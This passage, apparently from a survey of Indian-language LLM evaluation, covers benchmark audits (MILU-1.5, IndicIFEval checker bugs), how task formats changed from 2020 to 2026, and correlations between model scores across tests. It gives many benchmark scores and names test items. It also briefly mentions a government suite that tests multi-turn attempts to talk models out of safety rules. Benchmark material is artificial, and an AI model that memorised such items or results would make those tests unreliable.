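Cleaning can also change which model leads. Gemma-3-27B was four points ahead of Llama-3.3-70B on INCLUDE's Telugu questions before cleaning and almost two points behind afterwards. The new order is also uncertain, because only 285 questions were left. The weakest models' scores hardly changed, because they were close to chance on both sound and faulty questions.

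### The audit of MILU

NVIDIA and AI4Bharat audited all of MILU and published a corrected version, MILU-1.5, in October 2026. They repaired the faulty questions they could and removed the others.

| Fault in MILU | Removed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete question | 2,234 | 37 |
| Translation defect | 525 | 482 |
| Missing figure or passage | 480 | 0 |
| Malformed question | 172 | 232 |
| Duplicate answer options | 156 | 0 |

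These counts add up to 4,318, or about 5% of MILU's questions. Although a quarter of MILU is translated, translation accounts for less than a quarter of the faults. Most of the other faults seem to have arisen when software copied questions from websites and omitted part of them. For example, some answer options refer to "statements 1 and 2" when the question contains no statements.

Chalamalasetti and colleagues rejected 23% of their Telugu sample, a much higher share. They rejected a question if even one reader raised a concern, including that it was in English or that its answer was out of date. The audit's table has no category for outdated or wrong answers, so MILU-1.5 may still contain some. AI4Bharat also helped to build MILU, and an outside group might have counted different items as faulty.

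The gain of about a point and a half on MILU-1.5 was larger in languages where the team had fixed more entries. All three models tested on both versions gained almost the same amount, so the cleaning made little difference to comparisons between models. It matters more for comparisons between languages, because languages with more faulty questions had artificially low scores.

### Checkers that tested the wrong thing

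The auditors found the problems in IndicIFEval only when they read the prompts alongside the program that checks the replies. The data files by themselves looked almost entirely clean.

| Fault in IndicIFEval's checkers | Items repaired |
|---|---|
| The program never enforces the constraint | 2,171 |
| The program misjudges where an Indic word ends | 531 |
| The program replaces an Indic letter with a random Latin one | 379 |
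| The program checks something other than what the prompt asks | 107 |

The total is 3,188, which is more than a quarter of the benchmark's roughly 11,000 prompts if no item appears twice. In about two-thirds of the cases, any response would have passed the unenforced constraint.

The next two faults come from assumptions about English. A program often finds the end of a word by looking for a letter followed by a space or punctuation mark, but some common tools don't count Indic vowel signs as letters. The Hindi word *pānī* ("water") ends in such a sign, so a program that searches for it as a whole word can miss it in a good reply.

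With the letter fault, a prompt might require the Hindi letter *śa* six times while the program counts a Latin letter such as *q*. A good Hindi reply would almost certainly fail. If the prompt instead set a maximum for *śa*, nearly any Hindi reply would pass.

The audit found substantially more affected items in the grounded subset, which it calls natively authored, than in the translated one. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat don't explain why, but the choice of constraints is a likely reason. Format rules such as JSON work the same way in any script. The grounded subset has only rules about words, sentences and paragraphs, and a program has to process Indic writing to check those.

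"Natively authored" is also a loose label, because Gemini wrote the requests. The difference between the subsets therefore isn't evidence that Indian writers produce worse prompts than translators do.

NVIDIA and AI4Bharat report scores before and after repair for MILU but not for IndicIFEval, so the net effect of repair on IndicIFEval scores is unknown. Running the old and new checkers on the same saved replies would measure it without querying the models again.

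### Native authorship and repair

Questions originally written in Indian languages are more likely to cover what people in India need to know, in words they would use. They can still be incomplete, have outdated answers or use a script that the scoring program can't read. Translators can introduce errors too, but a reviewer can check a translation against the original. Reviewers often have no original at hand for a scraped exam question, which helps explain why the auditors removed most of MILU's incomplete questions and repaired only 37.

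Faulty scoring programs are the easiest to repair because the corrected code applies to every item and every saved reply, as with Gemma's Bengali numerals. Removing unanswerable questions also works, but it shrinks the test and can leave too few questions in smaller languages.

Translations are harder to repair automatically. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat translated English tests and had a language model score each translated item, accepting those that scored at least 98 out of 100. About 90% passed the first time. A model then corrected only the faulty phrases in the rest, and just under half of these passed the second time. By the scoring model's count, items with major or critical errors fell from 1,721 to 170.

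Native speakers reviewed every item the judge still rejected and a random 20% of those it accepted. They judged 26.9% of the accepted items they reviewed to be invalid, and found that 45% of the rejected items needed no change. The published tests include their corrections, but nobody reviewed the other 80% of the accepted items. If the sample was representative, about a fifth of all accepted items are still invalid.

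Many of these faults must be minor, at least in maths. Gemma-4-31B scored 97.8% on the translated MATH-500 test, which would be nearly impossible if a fifth of the problems had the wrong answer. A technical term left in English, one of the most common complaints, rarely stops a model from solving an equation. It would matter more in a test of Tamil vocabulary.

Reviewers judged 95.9% of the Nepali items valid but only 46.6% of the Tamil ones and 49.2% of the Urdu ones. Reviewers may have differed in strictness, since those for Nepali also edited 60% of the items they saw. Even so, Tamil speakers should check a translated test before anyone attributes a low Tamil score to the model. For GSM8K-Hi, annotators read every item, which is the safest way to repair a test of 1,319 questions but is expensive for a collection in a dozen languages.

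Chalamalasetti and colleagues recommend versioning tests and continuing to correct them. MILU-1.5 follows this practice, but scores from the old and new versions now coexist, so anyone comparing two MILU results should check that both come from the same version.

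## How the mix of tasks changed between 2020 and 2026

Some researchers repaired old tests, and others built new ones with different tasks. Kamath and colleagues wrote in 2025 that evaluation in Indian languages had shifted towards multi-task and generative tests. Many of the newest suites fit this description, but the paper's examples are weak evidence for the claim.

The paper describes IndicGenBench and IndicMMLU-Pro as assessing complex reasoning, creative understanding and instruction following. But IndicMMLU-Pro contains only multiple-choice questions, and three of IndicGenBench's five parts require short answers about a passage. The description also contradicts the paper's introduction, which lists both suites among tests that mainly suit base models and says that tests of instruction following are largely missing. Multi-task suites aren't new either, since IndicGLUE had 11 tasks in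 2020.

### Nineteen suites by date

A longer list of suites gives the claim a fairer test. The table below contains a selection of 19. Each covers several languages, subjects or skills, and its makers explain what the model has to produce and how they score the output. The table leaves out suites devoted only to translation, safety, speech or images. Earlier sections mentioned *BharatBench* (Krutrim AI Team, 2024), a suite from the Indian developer Krutrim, only by name.

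Each suite appears under the year a version first became public. INDIC QA BENCHMARK is under 2024 because *BharatBench* already cites it, although the published paper dates from 2025. The language counts exclude English.

| Year | Suite | Languages | Source of items | What the model produces | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | IndicGLUE | 11 | Mostly news sites and Wikipedia | Labels, options | Mostly percentage correct |
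| 2022 | IndicXTREME | 20 | New and existing datasets | Labels, options, marked words | Percentage correct, F1 |
| 2022 | IndicNLG Benchmark | 11 | News sites, Wikipedia, translation collections | Headlines and other single sentences | Word overlap |
| 2024 | IndicGenBench | 29 | Mostly translated | Summaries, translations, short answers | chrF, token-F1 |
| 2024 | Pariksha | 10 | Native speakers | Open replies | People, GPT-4 |
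| 2024 | INDIC QA BENCHMARK | 11 | Mostly translated | Answers from a passage | Word overlap |
| 2024 | MILU | 10 | Indian exams | Options | Percentage correct |
| 2024 | BharatBench (text part) | 8 | Written for the suite | Labels, corrections, translations, answers | Native speakers' ratings |
| 2025 | IndicMMLU-Pro | 9 | Machine-translated | Options | Percentage correct |
| 2025 | NVIDIA's Hindi suite | 1 | Translated, or written in Hindi | Constrained text, chat, answers, tool calls | Programs, F1, LLM judge |
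| 2025 | BhashaBench V1 | 1 | Indian exams | Options | Percentage correct |
| 2025 | IndQA | 10 | Indian experts | Open replies | Rubrics, LLM judge |
| 2025 | Indic LLM-Arena | Any | Visitors | Open replies | Visitors' votes |
| 2025 | IndicParam | 11 | Indian exams | Options | Percentage correct |
| 2026 | IndicIFEval | 14 | Translated, or generated from Indian texts | Constrained text | Programs |
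| 2026 | IndiVibe | 22 | Translated | Open replies | LLM judge |
| 2026 | Inspect India Evals | 15 | Translated, or about India | Options, refusals, open replies | Programs, LLM judge |
| 2026 | IndicQuest v2 | 19 | Generated from Indian sources, then translated | Short facts | LLM judge |
| 2026 | Indic-LLM-Eval-Suite | Up to 22 | Existing Indic tests, translated English tests | Most of the above, and code | Varies by test |

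The table below shows how many suites include each kind of task. A suite with several kinds of task counts once in each row that applies.

| What the model produces | 2020–2022 (3 suites) | 2024 (5 suites) | 2025–2026 (11 suites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label or option | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| An answer from a passage, a short fact or a number | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| A summary, translation or similar text | 1 | 2 | 1 |
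| A reply to an open request | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| A text that obeys checkable constraints | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Code or a tool call | 0 | 0 | 2 |

None of the three earliest suites included replies to open requests, but six of the 11 latest do. Tasks answered with a label or an option became less dominant after 2022, though five of the 11 still include them. With so few suites, a slightly different selection would change these shares. Adding Samiksha, for instance, would put open requests in seven of 12. The arrival of open replies, constraints and tool calls is clear enough, but small changes in the other rows mean little.

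### Addition and replacement

Judging by publication dates, the field as a whole seems to have added new kinds of test without dropping the old ones. The IndicNLG Benchmark tested headline writing in 2022, two years before MILU tested models on multiple-choice exam questions. Large knowledge tests kept appearing after that. Maheshwari and colleagues published IndicParam in December 2025, and its multiple-choice questions include matching lists, putting events in order and judging whether a reason explains an assertion.

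Multiple choice is even further ahead by number of questions. MILU, BhashaBench V1 and IndicParam together have about 167,000, while IndQA has 2,278 and IndiVibe has 110 requests before translation. This comparison overstates the importance of exam questions, because they take much less work to collect and mark, and because one good open question can reveal several things about a model.

BharatBench mixes old and new tasks. In its text part, models classify texts, answer questions about a passage, translate, correct grammar and explain Indian customs. One question is about the spices used in Chettinad cooking, from Tamil Nadu. The grammar items include errors that English lacks, such as a verb whose level of politeness doesn't match the pronoun. The text part has 300 examples for five tasks and eight languages. If that is the total, each task has only seven or eight examples per language,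 too few to compare models in one language. BharatBench also tests models on newspaper photographs, scanned pages and recorded speech.

*Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Benchmarks, Harmonization, Annotation, and Standardization* (Bhattacharya, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) is similarly varied. It includes NVIDIA's Hindi suite for assistants and BHRAM-IL, a set of 36,047 questions in four Indian languages and English that tests how often models give plausible but false answers. The workshop also held a grammar correction contest. The best GLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference, ranged from 85.7 in Hindi to 96.0 in Malayalam. Systems had to write whole sentences but could copy most of each one from the input, so these scores aren't strong evidence of good writing.

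Classification tasks have largely dropped out. In IndicGLUE and IndicXTREME, models sorted news articles, recognised names and judged the tone of reviews. Among the later suites in the table, only BharatBench has such tasks. In the five suites from 2025 and 2026 that still use multiple choice, the questions are mostly exam-style. Researchers therefore replaced much of the classification with both generation tasks and harder multiple-choice tests.

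Early suites tested generation by having models write a headline or summary and comparing it with a reference. Most later suites have models write a reply that a user might want, and a program, a person or another model judges it.

### Tests made for assistants

Suites built specifically for assistants are better described as replacing older tasks than as adding to them. NVIDIA's Hindi suite has no multiple-choice test. It contains IFEval-Hi, the school mathematics problems, the questions about documents, a test of conversation and a test of tool use.

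The conversation test, MT-Bench-Hi, has 200 items, each with a request and a follow-up. In one, the model must speak as the industrialist Ratan Tata and argue for investing in solar energy in India, then suggest policies that government and companies could adopt together. Kamath and colleagues had specialists create the items on writing, role play, the humanities and information extraction. They translated the mathematics, reasoning, coding and science items from English and had people check them. An LLM judge scores the responses from 1 to 10.

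BFCL-Hi tests whether a model can choose the right software tool and fill in its settings. In one item, a user asks in Hindi to rotate an image by 20 degrees and flip it horizontally. The model has to call the functions for rotating and flipping and ignore others, such as resizing. The 2,251 items are machine translations that nobody checked by hand, and the tools keep their English names and descriptions. The test therefore measures whether a model understands a Hindi request, but not whether it can write Hindi.

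Tool use also depends on skills that have little to do with Hindi. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B scored 86.3% on the Hindi mathematics problems but 49.5% on BFCL-Hi, the tool-use test. An NVIDIA model built for Hindi, about a hundredth of its size, scored 47.3% on the mathematics problems and 52.8% on BFCL-Hi. Testing only one of these abilities would give a misleading idea of which model is the better assistant.

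### Why new kinds of test appeared

Researchers needed new tests partly because models were scoring too high on the old ones. Models had nearly solved IndicGLUE's headline task by 2020, and OpenAI cited high scores on translated exams as a reason for building IndQA. But high scores do not explain the change in format, because a harder multiple-choice test can also bring scores down. On IndicParam, which uses specialised multiple-choice questions in smaller languages, the best model scored only 58%.

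The timing also doesn't fit well with the idea that the mix changed because models had maxed out the older benchmarks. The best model in the 2024 comparison scored 74.7% on MILU, so there was still plenty of room for improvement when NVIDIA built its suite for assistants in 2025. Scores on the new formats can also become too close to distinguish models well. On MT-Bench-Hi, all seven models with more than 20 billion parameters scored between 7.2 and 8.8 out of 10.

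The move from base models to assistants explains more of the change. A base model only continues text, so there is little point in testing whether it keeps to a word limit or holds a conversation. Every test of constraints or tool use in the table dates from 2025 or later. Assistants were necessary for tests in which a model gets an unfamiliar request and has to reply usefully, though some generation tasks were possible without them. In 2022, for example, researchers trained small models specifically to write headlines.

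Assistants also changed how multiple-choice tests are scored. *Inspect India Evals* reports that more than 40% of the replies from chat and reasoning models such as Sarvam-M put the option letter inside a longer phrase or explanation. Its scoring program therefore has to find the letter in generated text, even though the task is only to choose an option.

Cheap LLM judges made open-ended questions practical. Six of the eight suites in the table with such questions use a model to grade at least some of the replies, while BharatBench and Indic LLM-Arena rely only on people. Tests like IndicIFEval must have become more common for another reason, because a simple program checks the replies.

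Keeping costs low can also lead to a weak judge. Inspect India Evals uses Llama 3.1 8B as its judge so that laboratories can run the tests without paying for a commercial model. That model correctly answered only about a third of IndicQuest v2's English questions about India. A rubric supplies some of the facts the model lacks, but grading the answers still requires understanding them.

Many authors say they built their tests because chatbots are now used more widely. Khan argues that good English is irrelevant if a model can't understand a farmer in rural Maharashtra or a student in Tamil Nadu who mixes Tamil with English. In Shaastra's *Marking benchmarks*, an AI4Bharat researcher describes plans to test models on requests that Indian users care about, such as how to apply for a licence or use a government scheme.

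Concerns about deployment seem to have affected the subjects of tests more than their format. Inspect India Evals, for example, justifies multiple-choice questions on anatomy and clinical knowledge as a check on chatbots that advise community health workers.

The mix probably also changed because Indian-language benchmarks imitate English ones. English benchmarks had already moved from exam questions and common-sense reasoning to conversation, following constraints and tool use. MT-Bench and IFEval appeared in 2023, and their Hindi versions followed in 2025. Adapting a known test is easier than designing one, since the categories and scoring rules already exist. This also helps explain why old formats persist. For example, Inspect India Evals still uses a translation of MMLU, a test from 2020.

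The change in models seems to have made the new formats necessary, while English examples and LLM judges made them easy to build. Saturation and wider use added to the demand for new tests. These causes developed at about the same time, so none of the suites can be used to separate them precisely.

### Inside the Indic-LLM-Eval-Suite

NVIDIA and AI4Bharat released the Indic-LLM-Eval-Suite in October 2026 with the paper *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*. The suite contains 23 tests, which together cover eight abilities.

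| Ability | Tests made for Indian languages | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | IndiVibe | Arena Hard, BiGGen Bench, AlpacaEval |
| Instruction following | IndicIFEval | – |
| Mathematics | – | GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2026, FrontierMath (sample) |
| Science and engineering | – | JEEBench, GPQA, HLE |
| Common sense | – | ARC-Challenge |
| Knowledge | MILU-1.5, BhashaBench-multi, IndicQuest v2 | MMLU-Pro |
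| Code | – | HumanEval, MBPP, SWE-bench |
| Translation | IN22, Indic Translation Bench | WMT24++ |

The suite is much broader than IndicGLUE, but only eight of its tests (the four for chat, the three for translation and IndicIFEval) grade text that the model writes. In a mathematics test, a model may write a page of Hindi reasoning, but the score normally depends only on the final answer. The programming tests grade code. A model could therefore do well on most of the suite without writing good Hindi.

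Sixteen of the 23 tests weren't made specifically for Indian languages. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat chose existing tests whose tasks would still work after careful translation. They acknowledge in the paper that the suite has few tests of local knowledge, tool use and interaction. The selection therefore partly reflects what was available rather than what Indian users most need. None of the 23 tests is devoted to requests about licences or government schemes, so the work described in Shaastra may not have been done yet.

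NVIDIA and AI4Bharat built the tests into NeMo-Gym, a shared program for running them, which should reduce differences in how laboratories test models. They plan to revise the collection as models saturate its tests and better tests appear. HLE and FrontierMath, which contain very hard questions, should leave strong models more room to improve than GSM8K's school problems.

### The government's suite and a platform for speech

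India's IT ministry published Inspect India Evals in July 2026. It has six parts, which run on software from the UK AI Security Institute:

- multiple-choice questions from 29 MMLU subjects, in English and 15 Indian languages
- questions that reveal stereotypes about caste, religion, region and other groups
- requests about India's digital identity, payment and translation services
- harmful requests in English and four Indian languages
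- conversations that try to talk a model out of its safety rules over several turns
- open questions about India, with rubrics

The part on stereotypes gives two versions of each situation. One version omits which of two people did something, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that names the person from a stereotyped group shows bias. The other version includes the missing information and tests whether the model can use it.

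The part on digital services penalises both dangerous help and needless refusal. For example, a model should explain how to enrol in Aadhaar but refuse to explain how to fake an Aadhaar identity check. The five open models tested scored from 20% to 100% on this part. All five refused every request in the separate test of harmful prompts, so that test did not distinguish between them.

Sarvam-M and Gemma 2 27B tied for first place at 80% on the India Fairness Index, a combined score for safety and bias. Their scores are weak evidence of how well they write Indian languages. Only the open questions require a full answer about India. The suite widens the range of behaviour that researchers test but does little to measure generation.

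Voice of India began with speech recognition. Josh Talks (2026) describes a benchmark in 15 languages, made with AI4Bharat, and argues that systems with very low error rates on academic recordings often fail with real callers. The usual measure, word error rate, is the number of words a system gets wrong, adds or leaves out, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Voice of India's version accepts legitimate spelling differences, so it avoids one problem with word-overlap scores.

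In August 2026, AI4Bharat and Josh Talks AI launched a wider evaluation platform under the same name. Besides speech, it covers language models, documents in Indic scripts, safety, cultural suitability and Indian legal reasoning, according to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026). The founders present the platform as independent, but AI4Bharat also develops models and training data, so outside checks would still be useful when the platform ranks systems that AI4Bharat helped to build.

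### Which tests developers report

A new test has little effect if developers don't use it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, by Agarwal and Jain, lists the Indic tests that Indian developers had reported by August 2026. The table combines their findings with reports from three American companies.

| Developer | Model | Reported tests include |
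|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (2026) | MILU, INCLUDE, Global MMLU |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (2025) | IndQA |
| Google | Gemma 3 (2025) | IndicGenBench |
| Sarvam AI | Sarvam-30B | IndiVibe, MILU |
| Sarvam AI | Sarvam-105B | IndiVibe |
| Krutrim | Krutrim-2 | BharatBench |
| BharatGen | PARAM-1 | SANSKRITI, MILU |
| BharatGen | PARAM-2 | SANSKRITI; Indic or Hindi versions of BoolQ, ARC, TriviaQA, HellaSwag and MMLU |

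Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. A Hacker News summary of their *System Card* gives scores of 92.9% on MILU, 90.5% on INCLUDE and 93.2% on Global MMLU. These are multiple-choice tests, and scores this high leave Anthropic's later models little room to improve. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models and may report other tests for them.

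MILU comes closest to a common standard, since Anthropic, Sarvam AI and BharatGen all report results on it. But Sarvam AI reports them only for its smaller model, and BharatGen reports them for PARAM-1 but not PARAM-2. Agarwal and Jain say that the SANSKRITI evaluation reported for PARAM-2 is different from the published benchmark of that name.

The shift is smaller in developers' reports than in the list of new suites. BharatGen even reports results on a multiple-choice version of TriviaQA, which originally required written answers. Sarvam AI relies more on open replies, but it tests them with its own benchmark, IndiVibe. Developers may prefer multiple choice because it is cheap and makes their scores easier to compare with older ones.

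Agarwal and Jain also rate how mature the testing of each ability is. Indic languages get two points out of six, both for the range of tests that Indian developers report, and none for a shared standard or independent checking. Agarwal and Jain stress that the index measures public evidence, so a low rating doesn't mean that Indian models are weak. Of the 12 organisations that the government's IndiaAI programme supports, only Sarvam AI had published results for several kinds of ability.

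Two months later, NVIDIA and AI4Bharat ran both Sarvam models and eight others on MILU-1.5 under the same conditions. Such comparisons solve much of the problem of inconsistent reporting, although NVIDIA's own models were among the ten.

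## What the scores say about general capability

Suppose a company wants a chatbot for customers in Chennai and finds a model that scored 85% on a Tamil benchmark. To conclude that this model is good at Tamil and would suit its customers, the company has to assume four things:

- The test measures what its name suggests.
- Scores are comparable across languages.
- Abilities rise together, so a high score on one suggests high scores on the others.
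- A model that does well on the test will be useful to people.

### What a test measures

Social scientists call an ability such as "knowing Tamil" a construct, a quantity that nobody can measure directly, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains. A test is valid to the degree that its scores reflect the ability its makers say it measures. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists several kinds of evidence for validity. Content validity means the tasks cover the relevant ground. Convergent validity means the scores agree with scores from other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity means they don't merely follow scores for a different ability. Predictive validity means the scores forecast how a model will behave in use.

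*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only about half of the papers discussed validity and nearly all had a weakness in at least one area. According to *EvalSafetyGap*, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Discriminant validity is a particular problem for multilingual exam and maths tests. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) tested three strong open models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. INCLUDE's local exam questions ranked these six versions much as the English MMLU-Pro did, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The rankings from a translated maths contest and an English one were even closer, with a correlation of 0.94. The team also sorted one Qwen3 model's mistakes by hand, and more than 96% of those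 on INCLUDE's Bengali questions came from gaps in knowledge rather than misreadings of the Bengali.

A high score on a Bengali exam test is therefore weak evidence of how well a strong model handles Bengali beyond reading the question. A test that mainly measures knowledge in a strong model can mainly measure language ability in a weaker one. For example, the Malayalam model that lost 17 points on MILU when the questions were in Latin letters clearly had trouble reading them.

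The scoring procedure can also distort results, as it did when tuning for chat lowered models' MILU scores. It seems to have distorted some of the 2026 results in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* too. Muse-Glimmer-30B scored 95.2% on translated MATH-500 problems but 31.0% on the maths part of JEEBench, which comes from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Qwen3-30B was three points behind on MATH-500 but scored 68.9% on JEEBench maths. Muse-Glimmer probably gave its answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

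Sarvam-30B's translation results are just as odd. It scored 12.2 when translating conversational sentences into English, while the other nine models all scored above 40. Yet its IndiVibe score for usefulness was 63.1, the fifth highest, which seems unlikely for a model that can't translate simple sentences.

### Comparing and averaging languages

MILU's questions differ between languages, and even a parallel test may be translated worse into one language than another. The scoring can also be less reliable in some languages. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the best automatic measures agreed with human ratings most closely in Telugu, and least closely in Hindi for translations and in Marathi for summaries. A small gap between a model's Hindi and Telugu scores may therefore come from the measure.

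The gap between languages also depends on the task. On MATH-500, the scores of the strongest models in NVIDIA and AI4Bharat's comparison varied by only about three points across twelve Indian languages. On IndicIFEval, the scores of leading models varied by 8.5 to 11.6 points. Saturation explains part of this difference, since a model that averages 97% has little room to vary.

Scores for translation from English vary much more between languages. Gemma-4-31B scored 55.5 in Hindi, 44.8 in Odia, 36.6 in Assamese and 21.6 in Santali. Differences between the reference translations affect these scores but are unlikely to explain the gap of more than 30 points between Hindi and Santali. A claim that a model "supports Indian languages" may therefore be accurate for school maths in twelve languages but not for writing in Santali.

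An average over languages can hide such failures. In one of NVIDIA and AI4Bharat's experiments, a base model averaged 40.4% on school maths problems in Indian languages, or 43.8% without Odia. With about a dozen languages in the average, a change that large means the model scored below 10% in Odia.

A model's average score also depends on how the languages are weighted. Suppose model A scores 90% in Hindi and 50% in Maithili, and model B scores 80% and 70%. If the two languages count equally, B averages 75% and A averages 70%. In the 2011 census, Hindi speakers outnumbered Maithili speakers by about 39 to 1, so weighting by speakers gives Hindi about 97.5% of the total weight and puts A ahead, with about 89% to B's 80%.

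| Model | Hindi | Maithili | Equal weights | Weighted by speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 70.0 | 89.0 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 75.0 | 79.7 |

Model B scores higher when all languages have equal weight, and model A scores higher when languages are weighted by number of speakers. Weighting by speakers suits a service that can use only one model for everyone, because it estimates the score for a typical user. But it makes the test nearly a Hindi test, and a developer could neglect Maithili with almost no effect on the overall score. Equal weights prevent this, but they give Sanskrit, which has few speakers, as much influence as Hindi.

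Languages with more speakers don't always have higher scores. *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (2025) notes that models did worse in Odia than in Malayalam or Assamese, although Odia has more speakers than either.

Averaging over questions instead of languages also unintentionally weights each language by its number of questions. GPT-4o's MILU average of 74.7% counts English and each of the ten Indian languages equally. Pooling all the questions would raise it to about 76%, because English and Hindi have the most questions and GPT-4o's highest scores. For someone who needs a Maithili chatbot, the Maithili score and the lowest score in any language are more useful than any of these averages.

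### Five tests of Hindi assistants

NVIDIA's Hindi suite is a good check on whether abilities rise together, because Kamath and colleagues ran the same models on five quite different tests. The score on its chat test, MT-Bench-Hi, already combines several abilities, because the test has eight categories. The judge grades replies on subjects such as writing and role play directly, but compares replies on maths, reasoning and coding with a reference answer.

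The table shows the 2025 results for the seven models with more than 20 billion parameters, run with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Chat scores run from 1 to 10, and the others from 0 to 100.

| Model | Chat (MT-Bench-Hi) | Tool use (BFCL-Hi) | Maths (GSM8K-Hi) | Instructions (IFEval-Hi) | Documents (ChatRAG-Hi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8.70 | 61.3 | 93.4 | 73.9 | 29.9 |
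| GPT-OSS-20B | 8.51 | 54.6 | 80.6 | 69.0 | 26.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 8.31 | 62.4 | 78.1 | 67.7 | 45.2 |
| Sarvam-M | 8.25 | 48.6 | 82.3 | 71.6 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.10 | 59.9 | 89.7 | 68.1 | 32.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 7.83 | 41.5 | 77.6 | 66.9 | 37.9 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 7.17 | 49.5 | 86.3 | 68.7 | 47.5 |

Llama-3.1-405B did best at answering from documents and worst at chat. GPT-OSS-120B led in chat, maths and following instructions but came second to last on documents. Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two such rankings agree. The calculation for chat and documents starts with each model's rank on both tests:

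| Model | Chat rank | Documents rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 6 | −5 | 25 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2 | 7 | −5 | 25 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sarvam-M | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 7 | 1 | 6 | 36 |

The squared differences add up to 92. With *n* models, the correlation is:

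ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

For these seven models, ρ = 1 − 552 ÷ 336 = −0.64, so the models that did better at chat tended to do worse on documents. But two unrelated rankings of seven models would give a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in seven. The result also depends heavily on the two GPT-OSS models. Without them, the correlation is −0.10.

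Much of the negative correlation probably comes from how the documents test, ChatRAG-Hi, scores answers. It uses F1, which penalizes long answers, and some of its reference answers are only one to three words long. GPT-OSS-20B scored lower than Gemma-2-2B, a model a tenth of its size. Publishing recall and the length of each model's answers would show how much of the gap comes from wordiness.

Llama may also have had an advantage. When Google's translator handled a short answer badly, Kamath and colleagues used Llama-3.1-405B to translate it. Some of the reference answers are therefore in Llama's wording, and its replies may match them more often. The chat scores may instead favour OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, Kamath and colleagues warn, because the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

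The other tests correlate better with each other. All six correlations among chat, tool use, maths and instruction following are positive, ranging from 0.14 to 0.68. The correlation between chat and maths is 0.21 among the seven larger models, but 0.89 when the suite's eight smaller models are included. Hindi chat and maths scores therefore rise together from weak to strong models, but a maths score is a poor guide to which strong model is best at chat.

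Changing one setting can raise a model's scores on some tests and lower them on others. Turning on Sarvam-M's reasoning mode raised its tool-use score from 48.6 to 59.5 and its chat score from 8.25 to 8.60, but lowered its documents score from 40.1 to 37.1.

### The Indic-LLM-Eval-Suite in 2026

NVIDIA and AI4Bharat's results for ten newer models cover more abilities and languages. The table shows five of the tests. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The translation score is chrF++ for translation from English on IN22-Gen, and the chat score measures usefulness on IndiVibe.

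| Model | Science (GPQA) | Maths (MATH-500) | Instructions (IndicIFEval) | Translation | Chat (IndiVibe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Super-120B | 88.2 | 97.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 | 52.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 84.4 | 97.8 | 85.0 | 49.7 | 77.6 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 82.9 | 95.2 | 85.3 | 46.8 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 79.8 | 97.3 | 83.3 | 48.7 | 72.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 76.4 | 92.6 | 63.2 | 34.5 | 28.5 |
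| Sarvam-105B | 72.5 | 96.5 | 82.9 | 47.1 | 83.0 |
| Gnani-evon-v3.3-30B | 64.4 | 92.3 | 50.3 | 42.4 | 22.9 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B | 62.4 | 81.1 | 53.0 | 24.1 | 27.2 |
| Sarvam-30B | 59.7 | 95.5 | 45.5 | 17.2 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 58.5 | 92.2 | 66.7 | 36.9 | 31.4 |

Science and exam knowledge scores are the most closely related, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between GPQA and MILU-1.5. Translation and instruction-following scores also correlate fairly strongly, at 0.79. Chat scores correlate more weakly with MILU-1.5 (0.55) and GPQA (0.42). Their correlation with MATH-500 is 0.79, which is hard to reconcile with the GPQA figure, but with ten models such differences may be due to chance.

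The overall pattern still holds for individual models. Nemotron-3.5-Super ranked first in science but sixth in chat, while Sarvam-105B ranked sixth in science and first in chat. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat also averaged the scores for all the abilities, and these two models and Gemma-4-31B had the highest averages. They warn that the average hides large differences. Someone using it to choose a Hindi chatbot could easily pick one of the other two models over Sarvam-105B, even though both are weaker at chat.

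Easy tests can also hide differences between models in a single ability. Nemotron-3.5-Super and Sarvam-105B were less than a point apart on MATH-500, but they scored 57.6% and 22.2% on a sample of the much harder FrontierMath. The sample has only 12 questions, but Agarwal and Jain found a similar pattern in English. Sarvam-105B scored 98.6% on MATH-500 but 11.2% on the much harder HLE, where Inkling, another open model, scored 46.0%.

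Many languages have too few tests to check whether gains in one ability come with gains in others. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* examined 242 multilingual datasets. The ten best-resourced languages had tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 low-resource languages typically had tests for one to three. In the lowest-resource group, more than half of the testing was translation or classification, and only 1% was instruction following.

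### Separating the skills in a written answer

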